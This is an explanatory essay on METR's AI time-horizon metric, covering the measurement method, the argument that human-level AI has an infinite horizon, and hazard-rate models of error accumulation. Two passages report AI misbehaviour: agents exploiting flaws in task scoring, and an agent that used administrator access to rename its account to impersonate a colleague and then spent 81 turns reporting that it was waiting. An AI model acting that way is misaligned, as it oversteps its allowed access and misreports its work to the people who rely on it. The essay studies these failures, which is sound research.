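# What an AI task time horizon means at and beyond human-level competence

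## How a time horizon is measured

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working through many steps without a person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It should do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

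METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) to compare very weak and very strong models on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, do this badly. If the problems are hard enough to distinguish two strong models, every weak model scores near zero. Newer models soon solve nearly all of the problems, and then the benchmark can't distinguish strong models either. The time people take to complete tasks covers a much wider range. On the paper's tasks, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

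Kwa and colleagues trace the idea of grading AI by human time to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 defined a one-month AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. Ngo's definition compares the system directly with people, while METR compares it with a fixed 50% success rate and uses people only to establish how long the task is. The two approaches can give different results once agents are about as good as people.

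### Timing people

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The 2025 set had 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each could be scored automatically. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a person about eight hours.

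METR then pays people, called baseliners, to do the tasks while being timed. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they start each task with no prior familiarity with it. For this reason *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be quicker, sometimes much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

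People may take different amounts of time to finish the same task, so METR averages their times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. METR estimates that switching to the ordinary average would lengthen the averaged times by about 25%. Researchers estimated the time themselves for tasks with no usable baseline, as they did for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper.

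Only successful attempts enter the mean, and on the longer tasks just 286 of 558 baselines succeeded. METR's reason for excluding the rest is that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Still, a person who gives up after ten hours has provided some evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and found that agents' horizons rose by 28–47%, because the estimated lengths of the tasks changed while the agents' results stayed the same.

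### Fitting the success curve

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, because it can succeed on one run and fail on another. Kwa and colleagues made eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, for instance, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where needed.

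Every task now has a human time and a success rate for the agent, and the success rate tends to fall as the human time rises. METR draws a smooth curve through these points, the agent's success curve, by fitting this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers to nearly 0%.

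The remaining two symbols describe the agent, and their fitted values are those that best match its successes and failures. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. The second, β, is the steepness of the curve. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the task's length adds 1 to log t, so it lowers the log-odds of success by β.

For an agent with h = 16 hours and β = 0.6 per doubling, the odds of success (successes per failure) are multiplied by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, each time the task gets twice as long. A four-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so x = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the probability of success is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. The other rows follow in the same way.

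| Human time of the task | Distance from the 16-hour horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 16 hours | none | 50% |
| 64 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 160 hours | 3.3 doublings longer | 12% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. This agent's horizon is two working days, but it has roughly a one-in-eight chance of completing a task that takes a person four work weeks. It also fails almost a quarter of the time on tasks that take a person half a day.

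### Horizons at 80% and above

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, σ(x) has to equal 0.8, which happens at x ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the agent's 80% time horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two grew at almost the same pace.

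The 80% horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. The formula has only two adjustable numbers per agent, so the fit cannot change at the top of the curve without also changing at the bottom. METR acknowledges that an agent can therefore improve on long tasks and lose some of its 80% horizon. Suppose the agent in the example gets better only at week-long tasks, and the new fit gives h = 20 hours and β = 0.4. Its 50% horizon rises, but the curve is flatter, so its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to about 1.8, although the agent handles short tasks exactly as well as before.

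The measure stops being usable at very high success rates. For the original example, the formula gives a 99% time horizon of about five minutes, but nobody could check that figure with METR's existing tasks. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

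The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, and an agent can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes a human is a fairly rough guide to whether an agent will manage that task, and works better as a description of a whole group of tasks.

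The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere the straight line was close to right. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. This makes it harder to judge past progress from the chart, but it matters less for the long tasks relevant to present agents, at least within the range of the data.

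### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and they measure how demanding the task is. People often mistake them for the time the agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent that spends three days on a job a person could finish in an hour has still done a one-hour task.

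The other common mistake is to add up small tasks. If an agent solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand people could take one mathematics problem each and finish in about an hour, and they could divide up a search for a few planted sentences in a ten-million-word text in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The horizon measures what METR calls "serial human labor", which is work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

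This definition is harder to apply to larger tasks. A thousand unrelated problems are clearly separate tasks, but a year-long software project has some parts that different people can do at the same time and others that must be done in order, so it is unclear how much of the year should count as one task.

### Where agents stand, and what a longer reading would mean

Horizon measurements were never precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The main problem was that the test set had too few tasks that strong agents failed, and finding the point where success drops to 50% requires tasks both easier and harder than that point. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set, TH1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31,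 but this helped only for a while. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that results depended increasingly on the analyst's choices. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure, for example, had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 were unreliable.

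Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks from a newer set (TH2) that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

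If growth continued at close to that pace, measured horizons would soon reach months and then years. The arithmetic still works at those lengths. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, and the same β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 400 hours, or ten work weeks. The practical meaning of such a figure is much less clear. METR gives the example of a three-year horizon, which might mean that the agent could replace a person on a three-year project while receiving a manager's comments along the way, or that it could do the whole project without help. The tasks behind the measurements METR was discussing involved no back-and-forth with a person, so they could not show which interpretation is right.

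Kwa and colleagues remarked that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon". The formula can't produce that result when β is positive, because predicted success then drops below 50% at some length, which makes h finite. An infinite horizon would require a success curve of a different shape, one that stays above 50% however long the task becomes. Whether a real agent could have such a curve depends on why agents fail at long tasks and on how well people do at the same tasks. Both also affect what anyone could conclude about an agent if METR one day reported a horizon of a year, or found no length at which the agent's success falls below 50%.

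## The argument that human-level AI has an infinite horizon

Kwa and colleagues argue for an infinite horizon in a short paragraph in the appendix of METR's 2025 paper. They imagine an AGI that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%. Its X% horizon must be infinite because its success rate doesn't drop below X% at any task length. METR (2026) still called this a good argument in a January note on the limitations of time horizons. The argument matters to forecasters because a horizon that becomes infinite by some date has to grow faster than exponentially before then.

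Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The agent has at least an X% chance of success on each task that human experts can complete.
2. Every task with a human time is one that human experts can complete.
3. So at every human time, the agent's average success rate is at least X%.
4. So the success curve never falls below X%, and the X% horizon is infinite.

The second step holds for METR's own tasks because Kwa and colleagues had people complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. The third step holds because an average of numbers that are all at least X can't be less than X. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first step, and on what "can complete" means in it.

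Kwa and colleagues note that an infinite horizon means only that an AI can complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not that it is arbitrarily capable. A system only as good as a competent engineer could qualify.

One reader of METR's announcement of the paper made a similar point with chess. If people had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think to beat them, the rating would have climbed steadily for decades. Then, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, no amount of thinking would have been enough, and the rating would have become infinite. The programs' play improved gradually throughout, so the infinity would have come from using human thinking time as the unit.

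### The condition on the success curve

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, in the 2026 paper that tested METR's formula with a flexible curve, give a formal definition that shows when a horizon can be infinite. Let p(t) be the agent's success curve, its average chance of success on tasks with human time t. The horizon at success rate q is then

horizon(q) = p⁻¹(q)

where p⁻¹ is the inverse of the curve, which turns a success rate back into a task length. Nguyen and Fithian assume that p(t) is strictly decreasing, so that there is only one such length. But a strictly decreasing curve can still miss the chosen rate altogether. It can go on falling forever and never get as low as 50%, and then the inverse doesn't exist at 50%.

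For example, suppose an agent's success curve is p(t) = 0.6 + 0.4/(1 + t), where t is measured in 40-hour work weeks.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% |
| 1 week | 80% |
| 1 month | 68% |
| 1 year | 61% |
| 40 years | 60.02% |

The agent's success rate falls with every increase in task length, but it levels off at 60%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one week, while its 50% horizon is infinite. In general, if a success curve only ever falls, the horizon at a given success rate is infinite exactly when the curve levels off at or above that rate. So it makes little sense to ask whether an agent has an infinite horizon without naming a success rate.

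METR's formula can't produce a curve that levels off in this way, because with a positive β the predicted success rate eventually drops below any chosen level. METR's method would therefore give a finite 50% horizon even for the agent in the table, if the tests produced enough failures to fit a falling curve. That horizon would depend on which task lengths METR tested.

The horizon given by the formula approaches infinity as the curve flattens. An agent might succeed on 95% of one-minute tasks, for example. If each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6, its 50% horizon is 30 minutes. If the drop is 0.3, the horizon is 15 hours, and if it is 0.1, the horizon is about 6,000 working years. If there is no drop, the curve is flat and the horizon is infinite. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, expects horizons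 to grow in roughly this way. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he predicted that the slope would flatten as agents got better at long tasks, but added that this did not seem to be happening yet.

The curve is also an average over many tasks, so an agent at 60% might have a 60% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on three tasks in five and never on the other two. Real agents look more like the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% of sets expected if runs were independent and had the fitted probabilities.

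An agent could therefore have an infinite 50% horizon and still be unable to do two-fifths of the year-long tasks that people do, so it would not be human-level in the sense of the argument's first step. Human-level ability in that sense implies an infinite horizon, but the converse is false. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Lifland that the result would also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If the tasks that this agent always fails made up three-fifths of the long ones instead of two-fifths, its success rate would level off at 40% and its 50% horizon would be finite.

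### Matching people or passing a fixed mark

A system is usually called human-level if it does about as well as people do. The first step of the argument requires a success rate of at least X% on every task. Because people fail too, a system could match them without meeting that requirement.

In the online discussion below METR's announcement, one commenter defended the infinite horizon as a matter of definition, using a variant of Ngo's idea. In this variant, a system is a t-AGI if it can do basically everything that professionals can do in time t or less, just as well and more cheaply. An AGI can do everything that professionals can do, however long it takes them. It is therefore a t-AGI with t set to infinity, and there is no task length at which it stops matching people.

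The same commenter conceded that METR's horizon depends only on whether the agent can do a task at all. Under that definition, it is logically possible for horizons to grow smoothly for the next billion years without becoming infinite.

Some invented success rates make the difference concrete.

| Human time of the task | People succeed | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 80% | 90% |
| 1 year | 50% | 65% |
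| 10 years | 20% | 40% |

This agent succeeds more often than people at every task length, and twice as often on ten-year tasks. Its 50% horizon is still finite, between one and ten years. If the pattern continued, its human-relative horizon would be infinite, because there would be no length beyond which people succeed more often.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses METR's definition, under which an AI's horizon depends on its own success rate, not on whether it outperforms people. The forecast therefore says it is unclear whether even a superhuman AI would reach an infinite horizon.

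Kwa and colleagues computed a 50% horizon for their own human baseliners, as they would for an agent, and got about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, but an agent that exactly matched those baseliners would have the same horizon. Comparing agents directly with people still depends on measuring people accurately. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which makes such a comparison, the figure in the title falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks.

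Lifland prefers a definition that would bring the two meanings back together. He would define a task's length as the time a suitable expert needs to finish it, and assume that the expert always finishes eventually, because a person with unlimited time could try every possible strategy. People then succeed 100% of the time at every length by definition, so an agent that matches them must too. He also argues, without relying on a definition of length, that at some stage an AI will be very likely to finish practically any task sooner than the best person in the world, and that its success rate should then be close to 100% at every length.

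This works for tasks that allow any number of attempts. A programmer whose code fails its tests can keep changing it for a year. But a company that spends all its money on the wrong product usually can't start again, however much time its founders have. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly to keep human baselines affordable, and that real tasks can leave less room for error, especially when they involve competitors. The repaired argument is therefore stronger for tasks like METR's than for many projects that take people years.

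### Tasks that most people would fail

Another commenter on METR's announcement objected that METR computes human completion times from successful attempts only. This is reasonable for a task that most qualified people finish in an afternoon, but it gives strange results for very hard tasks.

The commenter's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved after about seven years of work. If only successful attempts count, this is a seven-year task. But many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed before him, so it would be odd to say that a mathematician can do such a thing in seven years. If an agent failed to settle a comparably hard conjecture, it would be recorded as failing a seven-year task and would look worse than human at that length, even though almost every human mathematician would have failed too.

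Filan made the same objection with a numerical example, in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An agent that succeeds on 30% of these tasks has a 50% horizon below one hour, although it is far better at them than people are. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive, but said that in practice METR had not had large numbers of people fail. That reply is somewhat reassuring for short tasks but less convincing for longer ones, since Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners' success rate on those was often below 50%.

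An agent with a 50% horizon of ten years completes half of the tasks that took ten years for the people who succeeded at them. People who attempt such tasks may succeed much less than half the time, even if they have their whole lives. The commenter therefore thought that this agent would probably already be an AGI, despite its finite horizon.

It also exposes an ambiguity in the argument's first step. "Every task that human experts can complete" might mean every task that some expert has completed at least once. The agent would then need an X% chance of repeating each recorded human success, including the lucky ones. No individual person comes close to that, so at a rate like 50% the standard is well above human level. The phrase might instead mean tasks that experts usually complete. That describes human ability more fairly, but it excludes tasks like proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which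 METR's success curve would include. On either reading, an AI that is only as good as a typical expert isn't guaranteed an infinite horizon under METR's definition.

The commenter who had defended the infinite horizon largely accepted this. If the definition of a horizon compares the agent with people, an AGI has an infinite horizon; otherwise, some unknown finite horizon already corresponds to the best humans. The commenter came away less confident in the argument from definitions.

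Faulty tasks could also produce a finite horizon. A longer task has more room for an ambiguous instruction or a bug that makes it impossible to pass. If the share of such tasks rose with length until it exceeded half, even a flawless agent would have a finite measured 50% horizon. METR guards against this by having a person complete each task first, which is practical for an eight-hour task but much less so for a three-year one. The theoretical argument excludes faulty tasks because nobody can complete them, but a benchmark can include them without its designers noticing.

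### The longest human task

Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, which makes a 40-year career about 80,000 hours. Hardly anybody has spent longer than that on a single piece of work, so practically no tasks above that length have a human completion time, and the success curve describes nothing beyond that point. If an agent's success rate stayed above 50% all the way to 80,000 hours, calling its horizon infinite would add only a claim about tasks that no person has time to finish.

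Suitable tasks probably run out well before that. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. One reader of its announcement suggested treating 160 years of human time as whatever an organisation of 160 people can do in one year. Others replied that extra programmers bring diminishing returns, because they must learn the project and wait for one another, and that some steps can only happen in sequence. Twenty people with eight years might achieve far more than 160 people with one. Counting an organisation's hours this way would also abandon METR's idea of a horizon as serial labour.

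The alternative is to imagine a worker who never dies, which critics of the *AI 2027* forecast found absurd. A thousand-year task would be one that takes an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with full internet access but no help from other people or AI. One critic argued that an AI that completed 80% of such tasks would be a superintelligence, so a horizon that long would indicate more than human-level ability.

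The reply was that the AI must get as much time as the human. If the graduate has a thousand years, the AI gets a proportionate amount of time, and an AI that succeeds under those conditions is no more superintelligent than the immortal graduate. This fits METR's caveat, since long tasks require extraordinary ability only if the AI has to do them quickly.

The reply also adds a condition that the original argument leaves unstated, which is that the agent has no fixed limit on time or computation. Under any fixed limit, every agent has a finite horizon. If an evaluator stops each run after a million steps, no agent can complete a task that needs two million. Kwa and colleagues gave agents budgets large enough that success rates stopped rising before the agents reached the limit, but the tasks were ones that take people hours. A test of the infinite-horizon claim would need a budget that grows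 with the task. Lifland limits that growth by counting a success only if the AI is at least as efficient as a person.

A finite system can handle tasks of unlimited length, contrary to an objection from a reader of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The reader argued that even a godlike AI would be finite and so must have a finite horizon, whether ten years or ten thousand. But a child who has learned to add in columns can add numbers with ten digits or ten thousand, given enough paper and time, because the method is the same for every column. Similarly, people don't need ten times as much memory at each step of a ten-year project as in a one-year project.

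The child struggles with ten thousand digits mainly because each column brings another chance of a slip. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* raises this as an objection to the whole argument. A sufficiently intelligent agent can learn to do tasks that are long because they are hard. But a task can also be long because it has many steps, and if there is always some chance of a mistake that the agent can't undo, its success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer. Its horizon is then finite at every success rate, however intelligent it is.

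## Whether errors accumulate over a long project or dividing the work contains them

The simplest way to model slips that add up is to give every minute of a task the same chance of ruining it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried this on METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent that has made no fatal error so far is always equally likely to make one in the next minute of human time. This chance per unit of task length is the agent's hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate halves with each additional stretch of length h:

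p = 2^(−t/h)

As before, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay by the same rule.

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. A 160-hour task is ten half-lives long, so the agent's chance of completing it is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. METR's logistic curve gives the same agent a 12% chance, more than a hundred times as high, although both formulas give 50% at the 16-hour horizon.

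Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Dividing the task differently doesn't change the risk, since an hour of work is as likely to fail as six ten-minute pieces if all six have to succeed.

The model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve did, better for some agents and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord compared the curves by eye, without a formal test. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent in that data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the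 noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones remain, so the combined curve would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

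In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the half-life model with one more adjustable number, k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and 0.37 for people. The AI estimates changed little from older models to newer ones. Newer models improved because their hazard was lower at every stage of a task, with little change in how quickly it fell.

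The table applies these values to the same 16-hour agent.

| Human time of the task | Half-life (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |
| 2,000 hours | practically 0 | 0.0004% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

An agent with the human value of k would be better at long tasks and worse at short ones than today's agents with the same 50% horizon. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but too slightly to settle which is right far from the horizon. The success rates in all four columns approach zero as tasks get longer, including the three in which the hazard falls, so a falling hazard is not enough for an infinite horizon.

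### How small the total risk must be

The exact condition follows from adding up the hazard. Let λ(u) be the hazard rate after u hours of human time. The total hazard over a task of length t is

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

and the chance of reaching the end without a fatal error is p(t) = e^(−H(t)). This is at least 50% exactly when H(t) is no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. So the 50% horizon is infinite only if the total hazard never exceeds 0.69, however long the task becomes. For an infinite 80% horizon the limit is 0.22, and for 99% it is 0.01.

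A hazard that stays above some fixed level, however low, will eventually exceed any of these limits. If a longer task is just the same work continued, the hazard must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to stay within them. Two invented agents show the difference. Both start with a hazard of 0.5 per week, and t is the number of weeks worked.

| Hazard after t weeks | Total hazard after a 50-week year | Success on a one-year task | 50% horizon |
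|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/(1 + t) | 1.97 | 14% | 3 weeks |
| 0.5/(1 + t)² | 0.49 | 61% | infinite |

The first agent's hazard drops to about a fiftieth of its starting value within a year, but its total hazard keeps growing, and its horizon is only three weeks. METR's logistic curve behaves the same way, since its hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The second agent's total hazard never reaches 0.5, so its success rate levels off at about 61%. This is a demanding standard, because once the agent survives the first year, its chance of ever making a fatal error is only about 1%, even if the project continues for centuries.

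The objection that closed the previous section is correct. If an agent has any constant chance of an error it can't undo, its horizon is finite, because that chance alone eventually drives the total hazard past 0.69. The horizon is at most 0.69 divided by the chance per hour. One fatal error per thousand hours allows a horizon of 693 hours, or about four months of work. One per million hours allows 693,000 hours, which is more than eight 40-year careers. If the error rate is low enough, the horizon is longer than any task a person has ever done, so the practical question is how low the rate of unrecoverable errors can get.

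### Long tasks and hard tasks

The same objection depends on the difference between tasks that are long because they have many steps and tasks that are long because they are hard. Making a video game with fifty levels instead of five takes much longer but requires little extra skill. Finding the idea behind a difficult proof might take just as long, even if the finished proof fits on two pages.

The infinite-horizon argument is most convincing for tasks like the proof, while the half-life model suits tasks like the fifty-level game. METR's tasks don't separate length due to difficulty from length due to the number of steps. Its eight-hour trading-program task has far more steps than its three-second question about file names, and it is also far harder. A rising horizon could therefore reflect more skill, fewer slips or both, and the two trends need not continue in the same way. Skill might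 improve until difficulty no longer matters, but slips would still limit the horizon.

The effect of errors on a long task also depends on how the task is scored. Suppose an agent gets each level of a game right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If it must get all fifty levels right, it succeeds 8% of the time, and its chance of success keeps falling as levels are added. If it needs only 80% of the levels, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, and adding levels makes success more likely. The same error rate therefore gives the agent a finite time horizon under the first rule and an infinite one under the second.

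On some collections of problems, human time is a poor guide to either kind of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In METR's original data, the average slope is about 0.6 per doubling, which multiplies those odds by 1.8. An agent approaching an infinite horizon would also produce a nearly flat curve, so METR would need another way to distinguish an agent that can handle tasks of any length from a set of tasks whose length is a poor guide to difficulty.

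### Whether agents' hazard really falls

An infinite horizon requires the hazard to fall, and it does fall in Hamilton's estimates. But averaging over different tasks can produce this pattern even if the hazard is constant within every task, as Ord had already noted in 2025.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 200 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on two-hour tasks, 47% on twenty-hour tasks and 25% on 200-hour tasks. The average falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails most tasks in the first group, then slowly because nearly all the remaining successes come from the second. A Weibull fit would give a k well below 1, even though the agent's risk of failure per hour stays constant throughout each task.

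Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that some mixture of constant hazards exactly reproduces an agent's success curve whenever that curve follows METR's logistic form and the agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which meets this condition. The curve is equally compatible with a hazard that rises during each task, as long as the tasks differ enough from one another.

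If failures came from random slips, an agent would often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, whereas if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, repeated runs of the same task would mostly agree. Zhao used this agreement to estimate k within tasks from METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any agent. For the strongest models, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard in nine of ten cases on TH1.1, but that number fell to zero when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times had been measured rather than estimated.

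The calculation also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy for the agent as a complete one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption in separate experiments, described below. Without the assumption, METR's data can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. There is currently no good evidence that agents' hazard falls as rapidly as an infinite horizon requires.

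### How people keep errors from adding up

People make mistakes constantly and still finish projects that take years. Someone who writes a 500-page textbook will make mistakes in most chapters of the first draft and usually still finish the book. An outline divides the book into chapters, so a bad month spoils only one chapter. Notes record what earlier chapters established, so the author doesn't have to remember it all. Colleagues read the drafts and try the exercises, and nearly every error they find before the book is printed is easy to fix.

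This makes most slips harmless, even if the author makes as many per hour in the tenth year as in the first. In the half-life model, by contrast, any error makes the whole project fail, so a long project has almost no chance of success.

If each step of a 100-step project goes right 95% of the time and any error ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If checks catch and repair 99% of the errors, an unrepaired error occurs in only 0.05% of steps, and the chance of success rises to 0.9995^100, or 95%.

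| Steps | No checks | Checks repair 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

The worker makes errors at the same rate in both columns, but checking raises the 50% horizon about a hundredfold, from 13.5 steps to 1,386. The horizon is still finite, and a 10,000-step project with checks is about as unlikely to succeed as a 100-step project without them.

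To keep the chance of success at 50% or more, the share of errors that go uncaught must shrink as the project grows. If each step has a 5% chance of error, that share can be at most about 14/n for a project of n steps, which is 1.4% for a thousand steps and 0.0014% for a million. Repeated checking can achieve this. If each round of checks independently misses 1% of the remaining errors, a second round extends the horizon from 1,386 steps to about 139,000, and a third to nearly 14 million. Each hundredfold increase in length requires only one more round, so a worker who adds rounds as projects get longer has an infinite horizon.

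This assumes that each round of checking catches errors independently, but a second reading by the same person often misses what the first one missed. If one error in a hundred is of a kind that the worker can't recognise, the horizon stays at 1,386 steps however many rounds are added. The benefit of more checking therefore depends on whether an agent misses errors at random or consistently misses certain kinds. In METR's data, runs of the same task agree much more often than chance would explain, which fits consistent misses better.

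Other research suggests that agents are poor judges of their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that a model's attempts to correct its own reasoning don't reliably improve it unless something outside the model, such as a test result, provides a check. The survey also found that the software around the model often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in better software. Notes, tests and retries are usually built into that software.

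For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its original error. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents later saw something that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

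In one example they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, using a company chat system. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else, addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

The sample contains only failures, so it usually leaves out runs rescued by a timely repair and can't show how often agents catch their errors. It does show that agents can have evidence of an error and not use it. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state, the simplest kind of repair, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan or the rules the agents were following, so they would have made the same mistake again.

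### Whether long work can be divided

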